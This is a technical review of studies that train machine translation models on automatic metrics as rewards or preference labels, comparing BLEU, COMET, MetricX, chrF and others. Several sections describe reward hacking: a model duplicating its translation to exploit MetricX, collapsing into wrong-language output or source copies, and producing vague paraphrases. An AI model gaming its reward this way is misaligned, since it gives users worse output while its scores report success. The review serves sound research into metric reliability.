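Training on COMET lowered BLEU in all six directions, by between 3 and 15 per cent. In English–German, BLEU fell from 28.4 points to about 24. The metrics diverged, but it is unclear whether the translations got worse, because Yan and colleagues did not ask people to rate any output. A hotel review is clearly a bad translation of a news story even without human ratings, but a loss of four BLEU points is harder to interpret because it could come from good synonyms or from missing details.

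The other metrics give some reason for optimism about COMET. BLEURT rose in all six directions, though by less than 2 per cent. Its rise is better support than the simultaneous rise in UniTE, because BLEURT uses the language model BERT, while COMET and UniTE both use XLM-RoBERTa. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same underlying model tend to move together. They also caution that several metrics can share a defect, in which case all may rise while quality falls.

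UniTE did less well as a reward. With the version that uses both source and reference, English–German BLEU fell from 28.4 to about 17, and BERTScore, BARTScore, BLEURT and COMET fell too. Only the two UniTE scores went up. The researchers group UniTE with COMET as possibly superior and more robust because the curves changed smoothly during training. That seems generous for this run, since most of the scores still fell.

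Wieting and colleagues had already proposed a metric based on semantic similarity in *Beyond BLEU* (2019) and, according to Yan and colleagues, considered it better than BLEU and suitable for MRT. The failures of BLEURT and BARTScore therefore do not rule out every metric that compares meanings.

### Three rewards with almost the same result

Ramos and colleagues saw no collapse with PPO. They conclude that COMET and COMET-QE are more suitable rewards than BLEU, but the differences are small. The table shows the models trained on COMET-QE-filtered data, before and after reinforcement learning.

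| Reward | German BLEU | German COMET | German COMET-QE | German BLEURT | French BLEU | French COMET | French COMET-QE | French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.45 | 85.5 | 42.0 | 75.9 | 35.62 | 80.5 | 13.5 | 68.1 |
| BLEU | 35.55 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 | 36.26 | 82.1 | 17.5 | 67.7 |
| COMET | 35.90 | 86.7 | 44.1 | 75.7 | 36.62 | 82.2 | 17.4 | 67.6 |
| COMET-QE | 35.96 | 86.7 | 44.7 | 75.9 | 36.25 | 82.4 | 17.7 | 68.1 |

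On German, training with neural metrics as the reward gave BLEU scores about 0.4 points higher than training with BLEU itself. The researchers take this as a sign that neural metrics are a better training signal. But the same results also support the opposite argument, because the model trained on BLEU has the highest COMET, COMET-QE and BLEURT scores. With only one result per reward, either pattern could be due to chance.

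The choice of reward also made surprisingly little difference. Training on BLEU raised the German COMET-QE score by 3.0 points but BLEU by only 0.1, while training on COMET-QE raised the COMET-QE score by 2.7. If three rewards that measure different things all produce nearly the same gains, much of the improvement may come from something the runs have in common. Perhaps all three penalise the same few bad outputs, such as unfinished sentences. A control run with a meaningless reward would show how much of the gain depends on the metric.

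On two smaller collections of translated talks, which Ramos and colleagues left unfiltered, BLEU rose by 1.4 to 1.8 points for German and 3.0 to 3.1 for French, while BLEURT fell by 0.1 to 0.6 points. This happened with all three rewards, including BLEU, so it is not specific to neural rewards.

The training may have been too gentle to expose a metric's weaknesses. The same paper also generated 100 candidates per source with the filtered-data models and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score, with no further training. The next table compares the resulting changes with those from using COMET-QE as the reward.

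| Use of COMET-QE | German COMET-QE | German BLEU | French COMET-QE | French BLEU | French BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the reward in PPO | +2.7 | +0.5 | +4.2 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| To pick one of 100 candidates | +11.8 | −4.0 | +25.6 | −5.6 | −1.9 |

PPO raised COMET-QE scores less than a quarter as much as selection did, so the models could produce translations that scored much higher. When selection raised the score further, BLEU fell by several points in both languages. The fact that training did not collapse under PPO is therefore weak evidence that COMET-QE would remain a reliable reward under stronger optimisation.

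PPO's limit on the size of each update may explain part of this restraint. Ramos and colleagues also generated training outputs by beam search, because sampled translations scored lower. Beam search makes strange texts that the metric overrates less likely to appear in training, but it does not fully protect against them, since the models that collapsed under BLEURT and BARTScore also used beam search.

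The comparison of rewards relies on automatic metrics. Human ratings would be especially useful here because a difference of a few tenths of a point on one metric often reverses on another.

### Rewards without a reference

Liu and colleagues looked for errors that MetricX-24 overlooks when it receives only the source and the translation. Their main example is an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that the model had to translate into Chinese. MetricX gave all four of these faulty outputs scores close to 0, the best possible, on its scale from −25:

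| Output | MetricX score |
|---|---|
| A Chinese translation followed by a second copy of itself | −2.91 |
| A translation into Korean | −2.36 |
| An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 |
| A Chinese translation with an added statement about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 |

The best model that Liu and colleagues trained averaged −4.28 for translation into Chinese. The comparison is rough because that average covers different sentences and comes from MetricX with references, but it suggests that all four faulty outputs could outscore an ordinary correct translation. The output with invented content scored best of the four.

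A model can exploit MetricX-24 by writing its translation twice. The metric was trained partly on input in which a reference simply follows the translation, so it can treat the second copy as a reference that matches the first. A small model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in every case. Larger models did not under the same kind of reward, so the effect of a fault in the metric differs between models.

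To see how these faults affect training, the researchers applied GRPO to LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open translation model for about 100 languages. They used text in 22 source languages, without reference translations, and chose translation directions in which the model was still weak. The next table compares the original model with one trained with MetricX alone as the reward and one trained with MetricX plus a check that the output is in the requested language. Each pair of scores gives the averages for translation from and into a set of representative languages. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that counts matching word pieces, and xCOMET is a neural metric that here gives the minimum score to any output in the wrong language.

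| Model | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU, from / into | xCOMET, from / into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 / 18.8 | 65.7 / 69.5 |
| MetricX reward | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 / 3.3 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| MetricX reward with language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 / 13.7 | 70.8 / 73.0 |

Training on MetricX alone led to a collapse. The model answered in the wrong language 92.4 per cent of the time, and its outputs were much shorter than the references, which averaged 62 tokens. The outputs in the right language were probably bad too. If they had been as good as the original model's translations, the average xCOMET score would have been higher, at around 5, unless they were in languages that xCOMET does not support.

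The wrong-language figure covers both copying the source sentence and translating it into the wrong language, because a language detector would count an English copy as the wrong language, just as it would a Korean translation. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way may repeat the source sentence, and that a QE metric can give such a copy a perfect score. The figure does not show how much of the collapse came from each behaviour.

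The original model already used the wrong language in 7.7 per cent of its translations, making this fault far more common than a stock sentence that turns up once in a thousand outputs. If the errors were spread evenly, 47 per cent of groups of eight samples would contain at least one. The choice of difficult translation directions probably made the problem worse. A model that translates poorly into Swahili may still write excellent English, so a metric that ignores the language can score an English copy above the model's best attempt at Swahili. The PPO experiments used English–German and English–French, where a model's translations can compete much better with a copy.

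With the language check, the collapse disappeared and xCOMET rose above the original model's level, but spBLEU fell by 3.3 points for translation from the representative languages and 5.1 points for translation into them. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to over-translation, meaning output with added content. That may be part of the reason, but the outputs were slightly shorter on average than the original model's, so extra length cannot account for the whole fall. Liu and colleagues then added a word-matching score to the reward.

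Human evaluators in this study compared only the model trained on the full, corrected reward with the original model. The model that answered in the wrong language had clearly failed and hardly needed human evaluation. But evaluators could have settled whether the model trained with only the language check had improved, as xCOMET indicates, or got worse, as spBLEU indicates.

Zhiwei He and colleagues had already studied over-optimisation of QE rewards in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024), and used simple rules to penalise suspicious outputs. Liu and colleagues cite that work and the BLEURT experiments as earlier reports of several of the faults they found.

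### A recent divergence, and a different kind of collapse

*Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that references do not prevent divergence in newer models either. The experiment used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write down its reasoning before translating. The training data was 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains, covering German–English and both directions between English and Chinese. The reward covered format and translation quality, with quality measured by BLEU, COMET, CometKiwi, or BLEU combined with either of the other two.

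When the quality reward came from COMET or CometKiwi alone, BLEU fell rapidly during training while the neural score stayed high. The problem therefore affected both COMET, which uses references, and CometKiwi, a QE metric that does not. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking and say that the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. They then added BLEU to the reward.

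The evidence for reward hacking is weaker than the term suggests. The researchers plot the fall in BLEU but don't state its size, and the graph's caption describes translation quality as improving under every reward. BLEU would fall if the model copied the source, which is clearly a failure, but also if it paraphrased well. In the main study's human assessment, a translation scholar commented on the finished model's reasoning in ten Chinese–English examples, which cannot settle whether the fall in BLEU reflects reward hacking.

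A COMET-type reward thus raised BLEU for Ramos and colleagues but lowered it in this experiment and in the MRT runs. One likely reason is that training optimised the metric to different degrees, as PPO achieved little of the available COMET-QE gain. The starting models also differed. Yan and colleagues began with models selected for their BLEU scores, so BLEU had much more room to fall than to rise.

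Ye and colleagues also describe a "reasoning collapse", which differs from the collapses under BLEURT and MetricX. The text the model wrote before each translation shrank to a few stock phrases. In Chinese–English, three templates made up about 73 per cent of this text, and one was just a statement that the model would translate the sentence into English. This collapse happened with and without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and also when the reward included BLEU.

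The translations themselves did not collapse. A model trained in this way averaged 64.2 across BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi on the in-domain test sets, compared with 62.0 for the original Qwen model and 64.8 for the researchers' full method, which first taught the model from examples of good reasoning. The quality reward scored only the final translation, so it did not favour varied or detailed reasoning. Two of the three metrics in that average were also part of the reward, so the gain over the original model is less certain than it appears.

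## What happens when the metric picks the better and the worse translation?

Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected translations. This can improve the model or badly damage it. So far, the outcome has depended more on which translations the metric compares than on which metric labels the pairs.

### Similar gains from two neural metrics

Xu and colleagues, who introduced CPO, used it to train ALMA-13B on pairs labelled by CometKiwi, by xCOMET, or by the average of the two. Both metrics scored translations without a reference.

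| Metric that labelled the pairs | Into English, CometKiwi | Into English, xCOMET | Out of English, CometKiwi | Out of English, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 81.50 | 86.74 | 82.66 | 92.76 |
| CometKiwi | 82.59 | 88.82 | 85.87 | 93.97 |
| xCOMET | 82.33 | 89.17 | 85.43 | 94.09 |
| Average of both | 82.43 | 89.11 | 85.74 | 94.05 |

Each metric gives a higher score to the model trained on its own labels, but always by less than half a point. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model really improved, because a model that had merely learned to exploit one metric should not have gained as much on the other.

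The argument is weak if the two metrics make the same mistakes, and both belong to the COMET family. Xu and colleagues therefore also used BLEURT, whose scores rose from 74.0 to 74.8 for translation into English and from 75.0 to 76.0 for translation out of English. BLEURT is a better check, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues note that neural metrics tend to learn from similar data.

BLEU fell from 31.9 to 27.0 for translation out of English. Xu and colleagues interpret score differences using a calibration from Kocmi and colleagues (2024), which estimates how often human judges would agree with a metric about which of two systems is better. By that calibration, the 3.1-point CometKiwi gain indicates a better model with more than 90 per cent accuracy, while the 4.8-point BLEU loss indicates a worse one with at least 85 per cent accuracy. The calibration is presumably based on systems not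 trained on CometKiwi's labels, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence from the CometKiwi gain. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for models this strong.

They also argue that it is hard to raise a metric's score without translating better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and supervised training on the chosen translations both slightly lowered the CometKiwi and xCOMET scores for translation out of English. From this they conclude that CPO's gains could not have come from metric bias alone. This does not follow, because CPO raises the scores more effectively than the other two methods and may also exploit errors in the metrics that the others do not.

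A small human evaluation provides better evidence. Four bilingual speakers each scored 100 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, in random order. The base model averaged 4.86 and the CPO model 5.16. The judges preferred the CPO model's translation in 37.5 per cent of cases and the base model's in 22.2 per cent, and the rest were ties. BLEU fell by 2.2 points in this direction, so a lower BLEU score does not always mean worse translations. But nobody rated the translations out of English, where BLEU fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points, depending on the language.

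If wrong labels were limiting CPO's performance, human labels should help. Xu and colleagues had evaluators compare Google Translate with GPT-4 on about 2,100 translations from English into German and Chinese, and discarded the ties. For translation out of English, adding the remaining 1,627 pairs to the training data barely changed the CometKiwi score, from 85.75 to 85.74, and raised xCOMET from 93.95 to 94.05. This is a weak test of human labels because the training data also contained about 20,000 other pairs. The metrics used to label those pairs were also used to score the results, so an improvement that only people would notice might not have shown up in the scores.

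Correctly labeled pairs can also be of little use. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues made the rejected translations by randomly deleting and swapping words in the chosen ones. These labels were almost certainly right, yet the CometKiwi gain for translation out of English shrank from 3.1 points to 0.5. A strong model rarely makes such errors, so it probably learns little from being trained to avoid them.

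### When chrF labels the pairs

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues kept Xu and colleagues' training settings and their candidate pool (ALMA-13B, GPT-4 and the human reference). They labelled the pairs with xCOMET-QE (xCOMET without a reference), CometKiwi or the lexical metric chrF. For each set of labels, they compared CPO with supervised training on the chosen translations alone. These are the scores on the WMT22 test sets:

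| Labels | Training | Into English, xCOMET-QE | Into English, CometKiwi | Into English, chrF | Out of English, xCOMET-QE | Out of English, CometKiwi | Out of English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Base model | 87.8 | 80.9 | 58.5 | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
| xCOMET-QE | Supervised | 89.1 | 81.5 | 59.8 | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| xCOMET-QE | CPO | 90.0 | 81.9 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
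| CometKiwi | Supervised | 89.3 | 81.7 | 60.0 | 92.4 | 81.9 | 50.5 |
| CometKiwi | CPO | 89.8 | 82.0 | 60.2 | 92.2 | 83.6 | 48.1 |
| chrF | Supervised | 87.6 | 80.8 | 57.0 | 92.2 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| chrF | CPO | 78.5 | 75.6 | 45.3 | 88.9 | 81.0 | 42.5 |

With neural labels, CPO raised both neural metrics in both directions but lowered chrF for translation out of English. Supervised training raised all three metrics in that direction. With chrF labels, CPO lowered every score, and chrF itself fell 13 points for translation into English. Supervised training on the same chosen translations did little harm.

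This is weaker evidence than it looks that a metric in poor agreement with people ruins training. A reference compared with itself always gets the maximum chrF score of 100, while ALMA's translations averaged 58.3 and GPT-4's 60.9. In this experiment, the chosen translation was therefore always the human one and the rejected translation always came from a machine, whatever their quality. The references had the lowest average xCOMET-QE score of the three.

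### Taking the reference out of the pool

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then changed the candidate pool and, separately, fixed which system supplied the chosen translation. All the trained models in this table used CPO:

| Labels and candidates | Into English, xCOMET-QE | Into English, chrF | Out of English, xCOMET-QE | Out of English, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.8 | 58.5 | 91.9 | 49.5 |
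| chrF, all three candidates | 78.5 | 45.3 | 88.9 | 42.5 |
| chrF, no reference | 89.3 | 60.6 | 90.8 | 51.1 |
| xCOMET-QE, all three candidates | 90.0 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 47.7 |
| xCOMET-QE, no reference | 89.9 | 60.6 | 92.4 | 50.7 |
| xCOMET-QE, reference always chosen | 82.0 | 48.8 | 87.0 | 39.8 |
| xCOMET-QE, GPT-4 always chosen | 89.7 | 60.4 | 90.5 | 50.2 |

Without the references, training on chrF labels no longer damaged translation into English. The resulting model scored 60.6 on chrF and 89.3 on xCOMET-QE, almost the same as the model trained on xCOMET-QE labels, which scored 60.6 and 89.9.

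In the experiment where the reference was always chosen, the researchers kept a source sentence only if xCOMET-QE scored the reference above at least one of the other translations, and used a lower-scoring one as the rejected translation. Every label therefore agreed with xCOMET-QE, yet the model's xCOMET-QE score fell by almost 6 points when translating into English and 5 points when translating out of English. Supervised training on the references caused no such fall, and the scores were 88.0 and 92.4, respectively.

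No pairs were mislabelled according to xCOMET-QE's scores, so mislabelling by that measure cannot explain this damage. A more likely cause is that any consistent difference in wording between human and machine translations predicts the label in every pair. CPO training can then lower the loss by making typical machine phrasing less probable, even where that phrasing is correct. Supervised training makes the references more probable without directly penalising the alternatives. The researchers did not test this explanation. Always choosing GPT-4's translation did much less damage, so always preferring the same source is not enough to explain the damage. It may matter that GPT-4's translations are more like ALMA's own than the references are.

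The choice of metric still mattered for translation out of English. Without references, xCOMET-QE labels raised all three scores above the base model's, while chrF labels raised chrF but lowered xCOMET-QE from 91.9 to 90.8 and CometKiwi from 81.2 to 79.4. Always choosing GPT-4's translation as the better one gave a similar result, so chrF may have ranked GPT-4's translation first most of the time.

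The references also seem to explain why CPO with xCOMET-QE labels lowered chrF for translation out of English. Removing them raised chrF from 47.7 to 50.7, while removing GPT-4's translations lowered it to 46.8. In the full xCOMET-QE data, the chosen translations averaged 76 chrF and the rejected ones 78. ALMA and GPT-4 averaged only about 60, so most pairs must have included the reference.

Average results on WMT23 were similar, but they varied widely between language pairs. CPO with chrF labels and references in the pool cut xCOMET-QE from 76.2 to 57.1 for Icelandic–English. For English–German, the same training raised xCOMET-QE from 96.3 to 96.9 and also improved CometKiwi and MetricX, while BLEU fell from 27.7 to 19.7. English–Russian showed the same pattern as English–German.

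Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues acknowledge that they did no human evaluation, so the German model could be better or considerably worse than the one it started from. They also report only one result per setting and did not measure how much results vary between training runs.

### Pairs from the model's own translations

A developer can avoid mixing human and machine text by taking both translations from the base model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each source from ALMA-13B and ranked them with xCOMET-QE. They took the chosen translation from those ranked above the model's ordinary output and the rejected one from those ranked below it.

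The researchers first matched the average xCOMET-QE scores of the three-system data, about 88 for rejected translations and 97 for chosen ones. CPO then gave nearly the same xCOMET-QE scores as before, 89.4 instead of 90.0 into English and 92.7 instead of 92.8 out of English. The chrF loss out of English shrank from 1.8 points to 0.5. They suggest that translations by one system share many properties, so choosing between them with a neural metric is less likely to shift the model's wording.

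With 50 candidates, the researchers could also control how good the two translations were. They built nine datasets by combining three average xCOMET-QE levels for the chosen translations (93.6, 95.8 and 98.2) with three for the rejected ones (75.4, 84.5 and 92.2). The base model's ordinary translations averaged 93.1.

The best combination paired chosen translations scoring 98.2 with rejected ones scoring 84.5. The gain was smaller when the rejected translation was too good or too bad, or when the gap between the two was too wide. Chosen translations should therefore be as good as possible, and rejected ones moderately worse than what the model normally produces.

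The metric should mislabel pairs with a wide quality gap less often than nearly equal ones, so mislabelling cannot explain why very bad rejected translations helped less. Like Xu and colleagues' scrambled sentences, they may contain errors that the model seldom makes. The differences were small, however. With chosen translations at 98.2, lowering the rejected ones from 84.5 to 75.4 reduced the trained model's average xCOMET-QE score from roughly 91.2 to 90.9. The same metric labelled the pairs and scored the results.

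### Labels checked against human preferences

*Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics* provides an outside check on Xu and colleagues' CPO model, which was one of the five systems that Agrawal and colleagues had the linguists score. For Chinese–English, the CPO model came last, averaging 66.0 out of 100. GPT-4 averaged 79.1, and two sizes of TowerInstruct, an open translation model, averaged 68.7 and 69.1. Xu and colleagues' metrics had put their model slightly ahead of TowerInstruct on the full test set from which the 200 sources came.

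For English–German, the CPO model led TowerInstruct by 3.2 xCOMET points, but the linguist's scores showed no significant difference between any of the five systems, so the metrics may have overrated the CPO model relative to its competitors. This does not contradict the human evaluation by Xu and colleagues, who compared the model with the one it was trained from.

Agrawal and colleagues used the linguists' scores to choose a metric for labelling new training data. The average of two sizes of xCOMET agreed best with those scores. Its Kendall's tau was 0.27 for English–German and 0.34 for Chinese–English, compared with 0.22 and 0.30 for Xu and colleagues' combination of xCOMET and CometKiwi. Agrawal and colleagues used the xCOMET average to build MT-PREF, a set of 18,000 preference pairs covering 18 translation directions. Up to six systems translated each source, and the candidate translations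 included no human references.

They then trained the smaller TowerInstruct with CPO on MT-PREF, on the same data relabelled with Xu and colleagues' metrics, and on Xu and colleagues' own pairs. The scores are for translation out of English on WMT23:

| Training pairs | Labels | chrF | COMET | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.25 | 84.32 | 85.32 |
| MT-PREF, 18,000 | Two sizes of xCOMET | 52.95 | 85.05 | 86.43 |
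| MT-PREF, 18,000 | xCOMET and CometKiwi | 52.87 | 84.86 | 85.90 |
| Xu and colleagues, 14,000 | xCOMET and CometKiwi | 49.87 | 84.89 | 86.35 |

Labels from the metric that agreed better with the linguists raised COMET by 0.2 points and left chrF almost unchanged. The gain in xCOMET was larger but is less convincing, because the version of xCOMET used for evaluation was also used in labelling the pairs. The choice of labels made even less difference for translation into English.

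With the same labelling metrics, using Xu and colleagues' pairs instead of MT-PREF had a much larger effect, lowering chrF by 3 points. The two datasets also differ in size and source texts. With 6,000 pairs from each, the chrF difference was still 2 points, but the labelling metrics also differed.

Agrawal and colleagues found that training on Xu and colleagues' pairs made the model's outputs much longer. They suspect that GPT-4's translations caused this, because GPT-4 supplied 45 per cent of the chosen translations, and the chosen translations were longer on average than the rejected ones. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' results suggest that the human references were responsible instead, since removing GPT-4's translations lowered chrF further and removing the references restored it. The two groups trained different models, and Agrawal and colleagues did not test the references separately.

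Agrawal and colleagues also checked how often a model gives the linguist's top-scored translation a higher probability than the lowest-scored one. The smaller TowerInstruct did so 53 per cent of the time before training and 60 per cent after CPO on MT-PREF. Supervised training on the chosen translations reached 59 per cent, so the rejected translations added little by this measure. Xu and colleagues' CPO model reached 50 per cent, no better than chance. This is only a rough measure of judgement, because the translations compared included the models' own, to which they probably give higher probabilities. No one rated the translations produced by the models trained on MT-PREF.

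### Old corrections as preference data

Human preferences do not guarantee good training pairs either. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied post-edits, which are human corrections of machine translations. Each post-edit provides a pair in which the corrected version is the chosen translation and the machine's original is the rejected one. But these post-edits corrected an older system's output, and the model to be trained, GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters, already translated better in most respects. The post-edits were still useful as examples of style and fluency.

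The researchers used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to run seven quality checks on the translations, including accuracy, fluency and adherence to the company's style guide, and counted how many passed all seven. For English–Hindi, supervised training on the post-edits raised the pass rate by only 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4. The researchers did not test CPO, but its likelihood term also pulls the model towards the chosen translation, which is undesirable if the model can already produce a better one.

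The DPO loss has no likelihood term. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct with DPO alone, both the chosen and the rejected translation became less probable, and chrF for translation out of English fell from 52.3 to 49.9. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen translation raised chrF back to 52.4.

Dhaipule and colleagues instead push both translations down deliberately and protect the model's own output. In slightly simplified notation, their loss is

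$$\mathcal{L}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_0(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much more probable the post-edit and the old translation have become since training began. Both also include a term that tracks how far the model's predictions have shifted at each token. The translation $y_b$ is the new model's own, $\pi_0$ is that model before training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. The term $\sigma(r_w)$ discourages imitation of the post-edit, while $-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ still favours it over the old translation. The last term acts only if the model's own translation becomes less probable than it was at the start.

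This method, StalePO, raised the pass rate by 14.9 points for English–Hindi and 4.6 points for English–Turkish. Professional translators checked 2,000 of the Hindi segments and found a gain of 13.8 points. Lowering the probability of both translations, protecting the model's own output and tracking each token each had almost no effect on its own. Combining the first two produced a gain of 7.4 points. Each method was trained only once, so the results do not show how much the gains would vary between runs.

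Using the post-edits as references reversed the ranking of the methods. Supervised training raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4 and had the lowest COMET and chrF scores. The post-edits kept much of the old system's wording, so a model scored lower on these metrics when it moved away from that wording. For example, the style guide calls for the English word "enter" in Hindi script, but the post-edits used a formal Hindi word. The metrics may still have been partly right, because the translators also found that 3.5 percentage points fewer of StalePO's translations passed the accuracy check.

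## Is a metric that agrees better with people also steadier to train on?

A metric that agrees better with people is not reliably steadier to train on. In the most direct comparison available, a metric with a good record of agreeing with people gave the most erratic training results. Most of the experiments described so far don't show how much results vary between runs, because they trained only one model per setting. Repeated runs were more common in research on statistical translation, the approach that neural networks replaced.

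### Tuning a statistical system

A statistical system scores each possible translation $y$ of a source $x$ as $\sum_k \lambda_k f_k(x,y)$ and outputs the highest-scoring one. The features $f_k$ come from separate components, such as a table of phrase translations and a model of fluent English. Minimum error rate training (MERT, which is not the same as MRT) keeps these components fixed and searches for the weights $\lambda_k$ that give the best metric score on a small tuning set. The metric score changes only when a different translation ranks first, so there is no gradient to follow. MERT therefore starts from many random sets of weights and improves each along one direction at a time, and different starting points can lead to different final weights.

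In *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010) tuned Chinese–English and Arabic–English systems to various lexical metrics. For eight of these metrics, they repeated the Chinese–English tuning five times with different random starts. Word error rate (WER) counts the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the translation into the reference. TERp also allows phrases to move and accepts synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR matches individual words, including synonyms, and penalises scrambled order. The table shows the standard deviation of the five test scores, measured with three metrics.

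| Metric used for tuning | Spread in BLEU | Spread in TERp | Spread in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR, precision and recall weighted equally | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| BLEU | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| METEOR, standard | 0.48 | 3.71 | 0.69 |
| WER | 1.37 | 1.31 | 1.10 |
| TERp | 2.53 | 1.31 | 1.95 |

The BLEU scores of systems tuned to TERp varied almost nine times as much between runs as those of systems tuned to BLEU. Yet Cer and colleagues cite earlier work in which TERp agreed better with human judges than BLEU did. A standard deviation from five runs can easily be wrong by a factor of two, but is very unlikely to be wrong by a factor of nine. WER, which has none of TERp's refinements, was also erratic, so the cause may be that both metrics count edits. TERp needed fewer rounds of tuning than most of the other metrics. The researchers suggest that it is either easier to optimise or more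 likely to trap the search in a poor solution, and the spread between runs favours the second explanation.

The two versions of METEOR come closer to a controlled test, because they differ in a single parameter. METEOR combines precision $P$, the share of the translation's words that match the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that the translation matches:

$$F_\alpha=\frac{PR}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}$$

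The standard version sets $\alpha$ to 0.8, which favours recall. If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word translation that matches 16 of them has a precision and a recall of 0.8, so $F$ is 0.80 for any $\alpha$. A padded 25-word translation that matches 18 has a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.90. Its score is 0.86 when $\alpha$ is 0.8, higher than the first translation's, but the two tie at 0.80 when $\alpha$ is 0.5.

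Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 cut the spread in TERp from 3.71 to 0.23, probably because the standard version does little to limit length. Different runs can therefore produce different amounts of padding, and TERp counts every surplus word as an error. Cer and colleagues do not report how well the version with equal weights agrees with people, but they obtained the steadiest metric in their comparison by adjusting how it treats length, without fitting it to human ratings.

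They also paid crowd workers to compare translations of 200 sentences per language. For Chinese, the workers preferred the system tuned to BLEU over the one tuned to TERp in 57.5 per cent of cases, and for Arabic there was no real difference. Tuning to a version of TERp with edit costs fitted to human judgements did no better than tuning to the default, with workers preferring its translations in 50.5 per cent of comparisons. For Arabic, they preferred the system tuned to BLEU over one tuned to a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings in 62 per cent of comparisons. The Chinese result for BLEU and TERp is one of fifteen comparisons and could be due to chance. If the workers saw only one system per metric, another TERp run might also have done noticeably better or worse, given the large spread under TERp.

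### A better metric that did produce better translations

Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011), in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about newer metrics. They tuned Joshua, a statistical system with a different design, to translate French, Spanish and German into English. Their metric TESLA-M matches word sequences as BLEU does, but accepts synonyms and gives little weight to function words such as "the". Four judges per language ranked the translations of 200 sentences.

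| Source language | Preferred TESLA-M system | Preferred BLEU system |
|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1% | 29.1% |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% |

The German result deserves less weight than the others because the judges there agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The French and Spanish preferences are large and show that changing the metric can improve a statistical system in ways people notice.

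The metrics in these two studies, however, barely differ in how well they agree with human judges. For translation into English, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng quote system-level correlations from WMT10 of 0.93 for TESLA-M, 0.92 for a version of METEOR, 0.90 for TERp and 0.89 for BLEU. The 0.01 difference between TERp and BLEU cannot explain a ninefold difference in spread. The 0.04 difference between TESLA-M and BLEU also looks small compared with the judges' preferences.

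Translations from systems tuned to TESLA-M averaged 26.6 words per sentence, compared with 22.4 for systems tuned to BLEU and 22 for the human translations. The researchers found that the shorter translations from BLEU-tuned systems often dropped function words and felt clipped, while those from TESLA-M-tuned systems did not feel too long.

TESLA-M combines precision and recall with the same formula as METEOR, with $\alpha$ at 0.8, which favors recall. This preference probably made METEOR erratic in one study, but it may have helped produce better translations in the other. Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether TESLA-M was also erratic.

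### Three hundred runs with the same metric

Runs tuned to the same metric can also differ. Clark, Dyer and colleagues (2011), in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation*, tuned two Chinese–English systems to BLEU 300 times each and two German–English systems 50 times each. The spread is again a standard deviation in BLEU points.

| System | Average BLEU | Spread on tuning text | Spread on test text |
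|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, phrase-based | 48.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chinese, hierarchical | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| German, ordinary words | 18.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| German, segmented words | 18.7 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Even with the same metric, the spread on test text ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the data and the system also affect stability. In every row, the runs differ more on the test text than on the tuning text. MERT finds different sets of weights that score almost equally well on the tuning text but do not generalize equally well. A developer who compared repeated runs only by their tuning scores would therefore underestimate the instability.

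This spread can reverse a comparison between systems. The segmented German system is better by 0.2 points on average. If run scores are normally distributed, a single run of each system would put the worse one ahead about 19 per cent of the time, and averaging three runs of each would reduce that to about 6 per cent. Clark and colleagues recommend at least three repetitions, and more for subtle effects. By that standard, a gap of a few tenths of a BLEU point between two rewards, each tried once, is very weak evidence of which reward is better.

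### Ratings with deliberate errors

A comparison of existing metrics changes many things at once. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, instead took a single score, sentence-level BLEU, and distorted it in ways that imitate human raters. They first trained recurrent networks for German–English and Chinese–English on reference translations. The models then translated about 165,000 further sentences per language pair and received one distorted rating for each translation. If $s$ is the true score, two of the distortions are

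$$s'=\frac{\mathrm{round}(g s)}{g}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s'\sim\mathcal{N}\big(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\big).$$

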